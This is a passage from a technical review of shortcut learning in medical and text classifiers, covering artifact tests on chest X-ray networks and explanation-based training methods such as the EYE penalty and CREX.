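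In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found the same problem in networks for detecting COVID-19. They copied the way earlier projects had assembled their data, taking negative films from one American hospital and positive films from journal figures and websites. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on films from Spanish hospitals. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the films, and the edges of the image.

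By 2026 researchers were treating such artifacts as a known hazard and looking for the mechanism by which they bias a network, or for ways to find them without a radiologist. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the individual components of a chest X-ray network that produce a bias caused by annotations on the films. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) deals with collapsed lungs and chest drains. Drains are a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers break a network's internal signals into 12,288 features, keep the 120 that best separate films with and without a collapsed lung, and ask a language model to rate how spurious each one is, without giving it any labels for drains. Because the language model supplies the domain knowledge, its ratings need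 the same scrutiny as an expert's list.

### Four causes and their tests

An artifact is only one possible cause of a mismatch. The table lists four, with a result that would support each.

| Cause of the mismatch | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model uses an artifact | Removing the feature or adding it to other cases changes the predictions, and accuracy falls on a shifted test set, where the artifact no longer predicts the label as it did in training |
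| The attribution is unfaithful | Changing the highlighted feature leaves the predictions alone, or the method highlights the same feature in a model that does not use it |
| The expert evidence is incomplete | Experts accept the feature as evidence when they see it without the model's output |
| The model found real signal unknown to experts | The feature still predicts the label in data collected in other ways, and a separate study explains why |

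Testing faithfulness first makes sense because the other three causes apply only if the model uses the highlighted feature. A network can contain information that it does not use for a given prediction. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a benchmark of 20 pathology models on image patches from 34 medical centres. Several models organised their internal representations more by centre than by biology, but this alone does not show that their diagnoses depend on the centre. The review recommends changing the suspected feature while keeping the clinical content the same, then checking whether the prediction changes.

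If the prediction stays the same, the attribution is probably unfaithful, unless something else in the input repeats the same information. The developer should therefore try deleting both together. (Researchers have also trained models to show misleading explanations on purpose.)

If editing a suspected artifact changes the prediction, the developer still needs a control, because any edit to an image can change a network's output. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative film. The swap lowered the positive film's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280 and raised the negative film's odds by a factor of about a million. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive film's odds as much, and only four raised the negative film's odds more.

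Adding or removing the metal marker would show that the X-ray classifier relies on it to detect pneumonia. Erasing the marker from the referral centre's films would cut accuracy there from 90% to 10%, and pasting it into the second hospital's films would cut accuracy there from 95% to 5%.

A shifted test set shows whether reliance on an artifact does harm, but a fall in accuracy at a new hospital does not identify the feature responsible, or even show that there is one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested other explanations. Accuracy fell in the same way when they used simpler models, and when they counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Good accuracy at a new hospital is not conclusive either. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. If either feature correlates with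 COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will still be accurate at the new hospital.

The best test set therefore breaks the suspected link, as Zech and colleagues' resampling did. This requires enough cases without the artifact, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that such cases are often under-represented in medical data. The asthma pattern is even harder to test, because if other hospitals also send asthma patients to intensive care, the pattern will hold in their records too. The danger then appears only when someone uses the model to decide who gets that care.

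Expert evidence is often incomplete because annotators tend to mark only enough to justify the label. A developer can show experts the disputed regions or words, mixed with random ones and without saying which the model used. The mixing matters because people readily accept a highlight that looks sensible. Experts may still disagree. DeGrave and colleagues treat the outline of the heart as suspicious because radiologists do not routinely use it to assess COVID-19. But *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) counts the margins of the heart among the clinically relevant regions, so a heatmap that is a mismatch in one study could be a match in the other.

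The hardest cause of a mismatch to establish is a real signal that experts don't know about. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that explanations of a trusted model can suggest new domain knowledge, citing a gene sequence classifier whose explanations showed which short patterns were decisive for finding splice sites. Accuracy on the original test data can't separate such a discovery from an artifact, because both raise it. New data collected with other equipment and in other places can rule out many artifacts, but not one produced by a medical practice that is the same everywhere. To rule that out, someone has to find out why the feature predicts the outcome.

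### Searching for an unknown artifact

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular artifact. Ribeiro and colleagues chose snow as the artifact themselves, and a metal token in the corner of an X-ray is easy to recognise once a heatmap highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations also help someone who does not know what to look for in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

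They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class in the training data. To check whether each model relied on the artifact, they took images that the model had put in another class and measured how often adding the artifact switched the prediction to the class it marked. They counted a model as spurious if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every artifact and class.

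Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods: the input gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. They compared heatmaps using SSIM, a measure of how alike two images look, and regarded scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the heatmaps for tagged images resembled an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag.

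| Method | Bone age, spurious model | Bone age, clean model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps of spurious models did highlight the tag, so a developer who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion by generating heatmaps for the right class on images that contain it. But clean models had nearly the same scores, especially on dogs, where the input gradient scored higher for the clean model than for the spurious one. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily reject a sound model.

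A developer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and clean models on such images. They conclude that the heatmaps would not alert anyone to a problem, but their figures make this less clear. For three of the four methods, similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak by their own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. It would help to know how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ. A difference is also useful only if a person who sees a single model's heatmaps can recognise that something is wrong. With the blurred background, all four methods had trouble showing the reliance consistently.

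The study also covered two other kinds of explanation:

- **Concept activation** measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it struggled with blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as particular joints, spurious and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.
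- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a test image with an artifact, the top of a spurious model's list contained more images with that artifact. The user still has to choose a test image that contains the artifact and notice what the listed images share.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about artifacts, the median rating of a spurious model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. With a warning, the median fell to 2 with concept activation but stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps or influential training images, and at 4 with predictions alone. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept activation led people to reject the spurious model, and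 only when they knew what to look for. The other explanations seem to have made people more doubtful, but a median of 3 is not a recommendation against deploying the model.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, give a partial reply. They replaced the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each artifact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

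Heatmaps from integrated gradients scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on one set of shapes and at least 0.98 on the other. Most surprisingly, on the second set, the classifier was still right at least 98% of the time for images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class it marked. The heatmaps for these images had no obvious feature that a person could use. Rankings of influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89 overall, and concept-based explanations between 0.57 and 0.74.

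Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In a test with invented explanations, perfect heatmaps of the artifact scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. The test used very simple images, but it suggests that some of the high scores for clean models could come from the measure rather than from real false alarms.

These results show that explanations contain information about artifacts, but they don't give a developer a way to extract it. A person looking at the heatmap didn't know what the artifact was, while the classifier had learned from 70 models with that artifact. A developer with one suspect network and no idea what is wrong with it has no comparable set of models to train a classifier on.

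Later work addresses both false alarms and unknown artifacts. *Feature salience* (2026) used images with watermarks and changes in lightness, and concluded that explanations are driven by how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. This would explain why the heatmaps of some clean models highlight a conspicuous tag. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution maps to look for several artifacts in one trained model, then alters the corresponding regions inside the network to see whether its performance changes. The intervention is important because a group of similar heatmaps only suggests where to look.

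### Why a match is weak reassurance

An attribution that agrees with the expert evidence can also hide reliance on an artifact. A heatmap shows which part of an image mattered but not which property of that part, so a radiologist who sees the lung highlighted will naturally assume that the network detected disease there. It could instead have detected a chest drain that crosses the lung, or the contrast settings of a particular scanner.

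Zech and colleagues show that information identifying the hospital can be spread across much of a film. They divided the final layer of their hospital-detecting network into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 films, an average of 35.7 regions per film were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. (Regions in a late layer also draw on neighbouring parts of the image, so a single patch of film might not be enough on its own.) Another network separated emergency films from ward films at one hospital without error. The researchers later found that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency films had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A pneumonia network could exploit this difference using only pixels inside the lungs.

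Heatmap resolution also affects whether a mismatch appears. In *Multi-centre benchmarking*, coarse heatmaps of correct COVID-19 predictions consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often in the lower lungs, but finer heatmaps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and annotations. A developer who scored only the coarse maps against a radiologist's outline could have reported good agreement. Viviano and colleagues question whether heatmaps can diagnose poor generalisation at all.

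After a good match, a developer should therefore check for artifacts inside the outline. For example, the developer can crop the films to the lungs and train a second network to predict which hospital each film came from. If it succeeds, the pneumonia network could be using the same information, and the developer needs a test set in which the hospital no longer predicts the disease. For collapsed lungs, the developer can measure how many of the cases without a drain the network detects. A diagnosis would also be most useful for these patients, because nobody has treated them yet.

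## Training linear models that prefer known risk factors

A developer who finds that an infection model relies on a ward code can delete the code and retrain the model. In hospital records, though, another feature that correlates with the same risk factor may take its place. Explanation-matching training uses the experts' list of known risk factors to make the model base its predictions on those features wherever the data allow. This is easiest to study in linear models, because changing the weights also changes what the model uses.

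The usual LASSO penalty does not favor the listed risk factors. It treats a risk factor and a ward code with identical values the same, and if their values are only similar, it tends to keep whichever fits the training sample slightly better.

### A definition with two constraints

Wang and colleagues give a formal definition of credibility for linear models. It concerns groups of correlated features that help to predict the outcome, and it has two parts:

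- **Structure constraint:** within each group, most features on the experts' list have non-zero weights, and most other features have weights of zero.
- **Performance constraint:** the model predicts about as well as models trained with other penalties.

The structure constraint doesn't apply to groups of features that don't predict the outcome, so a credible model can drop a listed feature that the data do not support. The constraint ignores the sign of a weight, as does a yes-or-no list of risk factors.

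### Why the obvious penalty fails

Two standard penalties seem to offer what the definition requires. A squared penalty, known as ridge, shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero, which suits the listed features. An absolute-value penalty, as in LASSO, makes many weights zero, which suits the unlisted ones. Let *A* be the sum of the absolute unlisted weights, and *B* the square root of the sum of the squared listed weights. The mixed penalty is

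(1 − β)*B*² + 2β*A*

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance.

Suppose a listed and an unlisted feature always have the same value, and their weights are *k* and *u*. The prediction error depends only on the total, *c* = *k* + *u*, so the penalty alone determines the split. With β = 0.5 and both weights positive, the penalty is ½*k*² + *u*. It increases at rate *k* as *k* grows and at rate 1 as *u* grows, so once *k* reaches 1, putting further weight on the unlisted feature adds less to the penalty. If *c* = 3, the penalty is smallest at *k* = 1 and *u* = 2, and the model relies mainly on the feature that the experts did not list.

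In general, the listed weight stops growing at β/(1 − β). The total *c* usually rises when the developer weakens the penalty, so changing the penalty's strength, λ, can make a credible model no longer credible.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with 100 artificial data points and two identical features. *Using Expert Interpretation and Reasoning to Guide Model Selection in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, includes the same experiment and gives the figures. With β = 0.6, the listed feature had the larger weight at the two strongest settings of λ and the smaller weight at the five weakest. With β = 0.8, it still had the smaller weight at the three weakest settings.

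With β set to 1, which removes the penalty on listed features, the listed feature had the larger weight at every setting. Wang and colleagues object that large values of β reduce accuracy. At one setting accuracy was 0.88, against 0.96 for their own penalty, but accuracy differs by almost as much between neighbouring settings, with no clear pattern, so this is weak evidence. They also object, more convincingly, that removing the penalty biases the model towards listed features even where the data do not support the list.

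### The EYE penalty

Their alternative is called expert yielded estimates, or EYE:

*A* + √(*A*² + *B*²)

With the two identical features, this becomes *u* + √(*u*² + *k*²). The table gives the value of each penalty for several splits, again with β = 0.5 for the mixed one.

| Total *c* | Listed *k* | Unlisted *u* | LASSO | Mixed | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
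| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.50 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

EYE is lowest when the listed feature has all the weight, whether *c* is 1 or 3. Tripling every weight triples the penalty, so the order of the splits stays the same at every scale. With the mixed penalty, the order can change with scale because the squared part grows faster than the absolute part.

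Wang and colleagues derived EYE from the mixed penalty. They set β = 0.5 and take the curve of weights where 2*A* + *B*² = 1. The new penalty for a given set of weights is the factor *t* by which this curve must expand to pass through them. This means 2*A*/*t* + *B*²/*t*² = 1, and the positive solution of this quadratic equation is the EYE formula. Any other value of β would only rescale the penalty, so the developer has only λ to tune.

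They chose that curve to favour the listed feature as little as possible. When the listed feature has all the weight, moving a tiny amount to the unlisted one leaves the penalty almost unchanged, so an unlisted feature that predicts slightly better can still gain some weight.

This restraint holds only when there is a single listed feature. If *m* listed features have equal weights and the unlisted features have none, a small increase in a listed weight adds 1/√*m* times as much to the penalty as the same weight on an unlisted feature. The ratio is a quarter for a list of 16 and about a sixteenth for a list of 264. The formula therefore favors listed features more strongly when the list is longer, regardless of the list's quality.

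EYE is convex, so in a linear model training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Wang and colleagues also prove several results for least-squares regression:

- If a listed and an unlisted feature are identical, the unlisted one gets a weight of exactly zero.
- If two listed features are identical, they get equal weights. If they are highly correlated and their weights have the same sign, the weights are close.
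- If two unlisted features are identical, the penalty treats them as LASSO does and has no preference between them.
- If all the features are uncorrelated, training sets small unlisted weights to zero.

The first result matters most for credibility, but it requires perfect correlation. No theorem guarantees the preference at a correlation of 0.9, which is closer to what a developer would find in hospital records. Even with identical features, the dissertation's figures show nearly equal weights at the weakest setting of λ. The exact solution has *u* = 0, so training presumably stopped before reaching it.

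### Tests with simulated experts

Wang and colleagues therefore tested EYE on artificial data with varying correlations. They compared it with LASSO, with elastic net (a mixture of LASSO and ridge), and with versions of LASSO and ridge that penalise unlisted features up to three times as heavily as listed ones. One test used ten groups of 30 features, half of them listed, with correlations from 0 to 0.9 within the groups. As the correlation rose, EYE's weights matched the list best, while LASSO's matched it less and less. In another, the features in each group were identical and the number of listed features ranged from none to all ten. EYE matched the list best or tied for best in every group.

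Another test was meant to show what happens when experts are wrong. Each of 100 simulated datasets had about ten groups of about 20 features, with a correlation of 0.95 within each group. Each feature had a one-half chance of being on the experts' list, and each group's true effect was drawn at random, so some listed features had almost no effect. EYE's total divergence from the list, measured by symmetric KL, was 0.44, compared with 0.93 for weighted LASSO and 2.48 for plain LASSO. Its AUC was 0.900, and the other methods' AUCs ranged from 0.893 to 0.900.

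This simulation covers only one kind of expert mistake. It always divides a group's true effect among the listed features, so within an important group the experts never list a feature that merely correlates with the real cause while leaving out the cause. That is the mistake to worry about in practice, because it gives an artifact the protection meant for a risk factor.

### Results on hospital records

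The *C. difficile* study used data from 143,602 adult hospitalisations, 1.09% of which led to an infection, at a large American academic hospital. The model estimated each patient's risk every day and classed a patient as high-risk if any estimate crossed the threshold. Wang and colleagues trained on five years of data and tested on the following year. For each penalty, they discarded the settings that performed significantly worse in validation, then chose the model with the fewest substantial weights.

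The intensive-care study used data from 4,000 patients in a public competition dataset, PhysioNet, and predicted in-hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of measurements. The table gives the average precision (AP) with which each model's weights rank the listed features, and the AUC of its predictions. The placebo list given to EYE is a random permutation of the experts' list.

| Model | *C. difficile* AP | *C. difficile* AUC | Intensive care AP | Intensive care AUC |
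|---|---|---|---|---|
| EYE, experts' list | 0.204 | 0.753 | 0.671 | 0.815 |
| EYE, placebo list | 0.031 | 0.748 | 0.589 | 0.792 |
| Weighted LASSO | 0.033 | 0.764 | 0.300 | 0.810 |
| LASSO | 0.032 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.823 |
| Weighted ridge | 0.031 | 0.768 | 0.209 | 0.810 |
| Elastic net | 0.031 | 0.754 | 0.153 | 0.818 |
| Listed features only | 1 | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 |

On the *C. difficile* data, EYE's average precision is about six times the next best score, a difference Wang and colleagues describe as an order of magnitude. This may overstate EYE's advantage. The other models all score below the 0.057 expected from a random ranking, and close to the minimum possible score of just under 0.03. Scores that low may partly reflect how the calculation ordered the thousands of features with negligible weights. EYE still scores more than three times the chance level. The weighted penalties were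 also at a disadvantage because they could favour listed features by a factor of three at most, while EYE can favour them much more strongly when the list is long.

Even EYE's agreement with the experts was only partial. In the *C. difficile* model, 98.0% of the features had weights below 1% of the largest weight, which leaves about 95 features above that threshold. So well over half of the 264 known risk factors had almost no influence.

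EYE's AUC was close to the best model's, 0.015 lower on *C. difficile* and 0.008 lower in intensive care. With only 1,000 test patients in intensive care, a gap of 0.008 could easily be chance. The results table gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether the *C. difficile* model met the performance constraint. The dissertation concludes that this work disproves a trade-off between credibility and accuracy, which is too strong a claim for these results.

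The restricted *C. difficile* model's AUC of 0.598 may reflect a poor fit as well as gaps in the experts' list, so the listed features may predict better on their own than this result suggests. Only about ten of the model's 264 features had substantial weights, although its ridge penalty would normally spread the weight more widely. In intensive care, all 16 listed features had substantial weights.

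A simpler method is to delete every unlisted feature that correlates strongly with a listed one and then train as usual. Wang tested this on the intensive-care data. Deleting features with correlations above 0.8 gave an average precision of 0.260 and an AUC of 0.789. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 raised average precision to 0.541 but reduced AUC to 0.760, and EYE did better on both measures. The simpler method does worse because it deletes features without checking whether they add information about the outcome.

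### What the placebo list shows

In intensive care, average precision was 0.589 with the placebo list, close to the 0.671 with the real one. Wang and colleagues don't say outright which list they scored the placebo model against, and how to read the result depends on this. Their wording suggests it was the placebo list. They define average precision as a comparison between the weights and the list given to the penalty, which is the list they permuted. They also treat the low *C. difficile* score as a sign that wrong expert knowledge does not severely bias EYE, which makes sense only if the score measures agreement with the wrong list.

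Their explanation of the high intensive-care score also fits this reading. They suspect that the listed and unlisted features are so highly correlated that both sets predict the outcome. This correlation would explain why a model could keep the placebo features, but not why a model without the experts' list would rank their features highly.

Such correlations are almost inevitable because the intensive-care features include several summaries of the same measurements. The listed features include the most abnormal value of each of 15 measurements in the first 24 hours, and the unlisted features include the maximum, mean and minimum of the same measurements over 48 hours. A random list of 16 features will therefore often include a close substitute for a listed one. For the same reason, some of the apparent disagreement between LASSO's features and the experts' is trivial. A clinician who expects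 a model to use a patient's worst glucose reading from the first day would hardly object if it used the highest reading over two days instead.

A high score after EYE training mainly shows that the penalty worked. In intensive care, training with the experts' list gave a score only 0.082 higher than training with a randomly permuted list, and an AUC 0.023 higher. Anyone using EYE should train with several permuted lists and report the spread of scores, since a single one could score unusually high or low by chance.

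On *C. difficile*, the real list scored 0.204 and the random placebo list 0.031, so the choice of list clearly mattered. AUC was almost the same with either list, so the random one did little harm to the predictions. But a random list is easy to reject, since most of the 4,739 variables probably have little to do with infection.

A plausible but mistaken list would be more dangerous. If experts listed a ward code but left out the drug it stands in for, and the two features were identical in the data, EYE would give all the weight to the ward code. Wang and colleagues did not test such a list.

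The 2018 paper suggested that a credible model would perform better when an artifact stops predicting the outcome, but it did not test this. The *C. difficile* test used data from a later year, but the paper did not identify any correlation that had changed by then, and EYE had no advantage in AUC. The intensive-care test used a random split of the same patients. Evidence of greater robustness came later.

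### From listed features to learned concepts

A list of risk factors is little use for an X-ray, because a radiologist cannot say in advance which pixels matter. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) therefore applies EYE to concepts, which are quantities a network computes from the image, such as the colour of a bird's beak. The model's final layer combines known concepts with features from an ordinary network. EYE treats the concepts as listed and the other features as unlisted.

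A model that used only known concepts could avoid many artifacts, but it would lose anything the experts had failed to mention. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues give the example of a model for acute respiratory failure that used "saber sheath trachea", a deformity of the windpipe, as a sign of chronic lung disease. The sign is medically relevant, but most clinicians asked to list signs of the disease would name overinflated lungs and omit this one.

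The method assumes that changing the artifact leaves the known concepts unchanged, and that the artifact adds nothing to the prediction once the model has those concepts. A developer cannot test either assumption without knowing what the artifact is.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of a known concept and an unknown one, and an artifact always equals the known concept in the training data. As with two identical features, any split of the weight between the known concept and the artifact fits equally well, and a ridge penalty would divide it evenly. If the assumptions hold, EYE gives the artifact a weight of zero and keeps the unknown concept, because the model needs that concept to predict accurately. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues prove this for linear models.

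They tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The known concepts came from a network that predicted attributes such as beak colour. For the artifact, they added visual noise to the training photographs and linked the amount of noise to the species. They then tested on photographs with the same link and on photographs without added noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Noise linked to species | No added noise |
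|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Known concepts only | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Concepts and network, no EYE penalty | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Concepts and network, with EYE | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Concepts first, then network | 75.6 | 76.0 |

The last model first predicts from the concepts, then adds the output of a network trained to correct the remaining errors. It did well here, but it can learn to use an artifact that correlates with unknown concepts, since both can help explain those errors.

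On the clean photographs, EYE beat the ordinary network by 19.4 points. Adding the concepts contributed 13.9 points of this gain, and the penalty contributed the other 5.5. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues trained the concept network on photographs with random noise that had no link to species, so it had a chance to learn to ignore noise, and this may account for some of the gain from the concepts. A useful control would be features from a network trained with the same random noise on labels unrelated to bird anatomy.

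EYE kept its advantage over the ordinary network until every concept had been replaced with random numbers. The method also worked when the concept network was trained on photographs in which noise was partly linked to species, and failed only when the link was complete.

The harder test was to detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the artifact. Male sex had a correlation of 0.65 with the diagnosis in the training data. For the known concepts, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues used the last layer of a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, a related condition. The experts therefore only had to choose a related task, which is much less work than marking thousands of features but also much weaker evidence, because nobody knows what each of the layer's 2,048 numbers represents.

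One experiment varied the correlation between sex and diagnosis in the test data from −1 to 1. Every model did much worse when the correlation reversed, but EYE did better than the alternatives across the range. However, the dissertation reports that when the correlation in training was 0.70 or higher, the model that used only known concepts did better than EYE on test data that differed greatly from the training data. A developer who expects a severe shift may do better to leave out the unknown concepts.

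Neither artifact is confined to one part of the image, and Wang, Jabbour and colleagues warn that attributions do not easily reveal them. The shifted test sets exposed the ordinary network's reliance on noise and sex.

Wang, Jabbour and colleagues choose the largest λ at which validation accuracy is not statistically worse than an ordinary model's. On the bird photographs, increasing λ up to that value steadily improved accuracy on clean images, according to the dissertation. This rule doesn't require data without the artifact, which a developer may not have.

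The dissertation also returns to the intensive-care data with a linear model. Wang treated every unlisted feature that correlated strongly with a listed one as an artifact and set it to zero in the test data. EYE performed best when only very highly correlated features counted as artifacts. With a looser definition, it came second to the model that used only listed features. This test favours EYE because it removes exactly the features that the penalty discourages.

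### Artifacts that replace unknown features

EYE is designed to handle artifacts that duplicate something on the experts' list. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that EYE can make matters worse when an artifact stands in for features not on the list.

The EYE penalty can increase a model's reliance on an artifact. Suppose the outcome depends equally on two unlisted features, and in the training data an artifact equals their sum. A model can give each real feature a weight of 1, for a total unlisted weight of 2, or it can give the artifact a weight of 1 and the real features 0, for a total of 1. EYE penalises the total unlisted weight, so it favours using only the artifact. Ordinary least-squares training that starts from zero weights and has no penalty would give the artifact a weight of two thirds and each real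 feature one third.

Hong and colleagues simulated data with two known features, two unknown features and one artifact. When the artifact correlated only with the known features, EYE and the other penalties greatly reduced its influence. When it also correlated with the unknown features, LASSO, ridge and EYE all increased the model's dependence on it. These three penalties also failed when the artifact was a noisy copy of the outcome.

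One method, which penalises each feature in inverse proportion to an estimate of its causal effect, succeeded in all three cases. But Hong and colleagues set the estimate to 0.001 for the artifact and 1 for every other feature. Choosing those values requires knowing which feature is the artifact, and someone who knows that can usually delete the feature instead.

These results are consistent with the proof by Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, which covers an artifact that adds nothing once the model has the known concepts. Hong and colleagues' harmful artifacts carry information that the known concepts lack. The two papers suggest that EYE is reasonable when the list covers most of what matters, but risky when it has large gaps. A developer can't judge how complete the list is from the agreement score, because the score doesn't account for features that the experts left out.

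Hong and colleagues also ran tests on less artificial data, with mixed results. The penalties worked well on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in training. On sentence pairs in which negation words marked contradictions, they reduced the model's reliance on those words only when they were strong enough to harm its predictions. They had little success when the task was to predict the length of intensive-care stays from data with ten added artifacts. But for this task, the researchers counted a feature as known if its correlation with length of stay was above 0.1, so we can't infer from the result how a real expert's list would perform.

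After training, experts can also remove concepts they consider irrelevant. According to *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention* (2025), removal alone is not enough if the network's concepts are incomplete or mixed together, so the paper's method combines removal with retraining.

Hong and colleagues also tested a small neural network in their simulations, applying the penalties to its first-layer weights. This time the penalties failed even when the artifact correlated only with known features. Later layers can amplify a signal that the first layer has made small, so the network can still rely heavily on a feature with small first-layer weights. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues avoid this problem by applying EYE to the final layer, which is linear.

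## Training neural networks to match highlighted words

The weights of a neural network do not show which features it uses, so penalising the weights gives a developer little control. The developer can instead compute an explanation of each prediction during training and penalise the network when that explanation departs from the expert evidence. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) gives the general form of this training, in which the network minimises

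*L*(classification) + λ *L*(explanation)

The first term is the ordinary loss, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second is small when the explanation agrees with the highlights, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The network uses the highlights only during training and classifies new texts without them.

CREX, the version by Du and colleagues, has one explanation loss for words outside the highlights, one for texts with the highlights removed, and one for texts that nobody has highlighted.

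### The loss outside the highlights

CREX measures the contribution of a phrase, or of a whole sentence in long documents, by omitting it. The contribution is the difference between the network's outputs with and without that text, so training can change it by adjusting the weights, just as it changes the prediction.

The confident-explanation loss penalises contributions from words outside the highlights. Suppose an expert highlights the first two words of a four-word text, and the four words contribute 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 to the predicted class in a two-class task. The loss is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. We need only one class because the two probabilities add up to 1, so deleting a word changes them by equal and opposite amounts.

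When the contributions add up to 1, as they do here, this loss is 1 minus the share inside the evidence. Like that score, it does not penalize a network for ignoring some of the highlighted words, so a network that relied on the first word alone would have a loss of zero. This can be an advantage, since annotators sometimes highlight words that do not help to predict the label. In real texts some contributions are negative, so a developer should add up absolute values. Otherwise, two unhighlighted words that contribute 0.20 and −0.20 would cancel out.

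Phrase omission also spreads a highlighted word's contribution to words just outside the highlight. Suppose a network uses only the second of the four words, and deleting that word lowers the prediction by 0.40. With two-word phrases, deleting words 1 and 2 or words 2 and 3 lowers the prediction by 0.40, and deleting words 3 and 4 doesn't change it. Averaging over the phrases that contain each word gives contributions of (0.40, 0.40, 0.20, 0). The loss is 0.20, although the network uses nothing outside the highlights. A developer could avoid this by not penalising words right next to a highlight.

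### The loss when the highlights are gone

The uncertain-explanation loss applies to the same text with the highlighted words removed. Without that evidence, the remaining words should not favour either class, and the loss penalises the network if they do.

This can catch reliance that the first loss misses. For example, a positive film review might contain highlighted praise and mention a famous director, and the network might predict "positive" from either one alone. Deleting only the director's name doesn't change the prediction, because the praise remains, so the name adds nothing to the confident-explanation loss. Once the praise is deleted, the prediction depends entirely on the name.

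The loss works as intended only if the highlights include all the evidence, which they rarely do. Judging by DeYoung and colleagues' exhaustive annotation, about 60% of the evidence in the film reviews that Du and colleagues used lies outside the original highlights. A network that remains confident without the highlighted words may be relying on legitimate praise that the annotator skipped, and the loss penalizes it for that.

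Working with whole sentences reduces this problem. According to *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), a film review has 32 sentences on average, and about eight of them contain highlights. Treating those eight entirely as evidence marks a quarter of the sentences. However, training can then no longer discourage the model from relying on an artifact, such as an actor's name, that appears in the same sentence as praise.

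A network can also learn to change its output only for texts with pieces missing, as in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. The loss would then fall even though the network still used the director's name on complete reviews as before. Deleting whole sentences is less obvious than deleting single words, but a review with all its opinions removed still looks odd.

### An earlier version for linear classifiers

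Zaidan and colleagues had a similar idea in 2007, when they collected the film-review highlights. They made several contrast examples from each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. They then trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier, to classify the original review with more confidence than any of its contrast examples. Training penalized any shortfall in the score difference below a margin μ.

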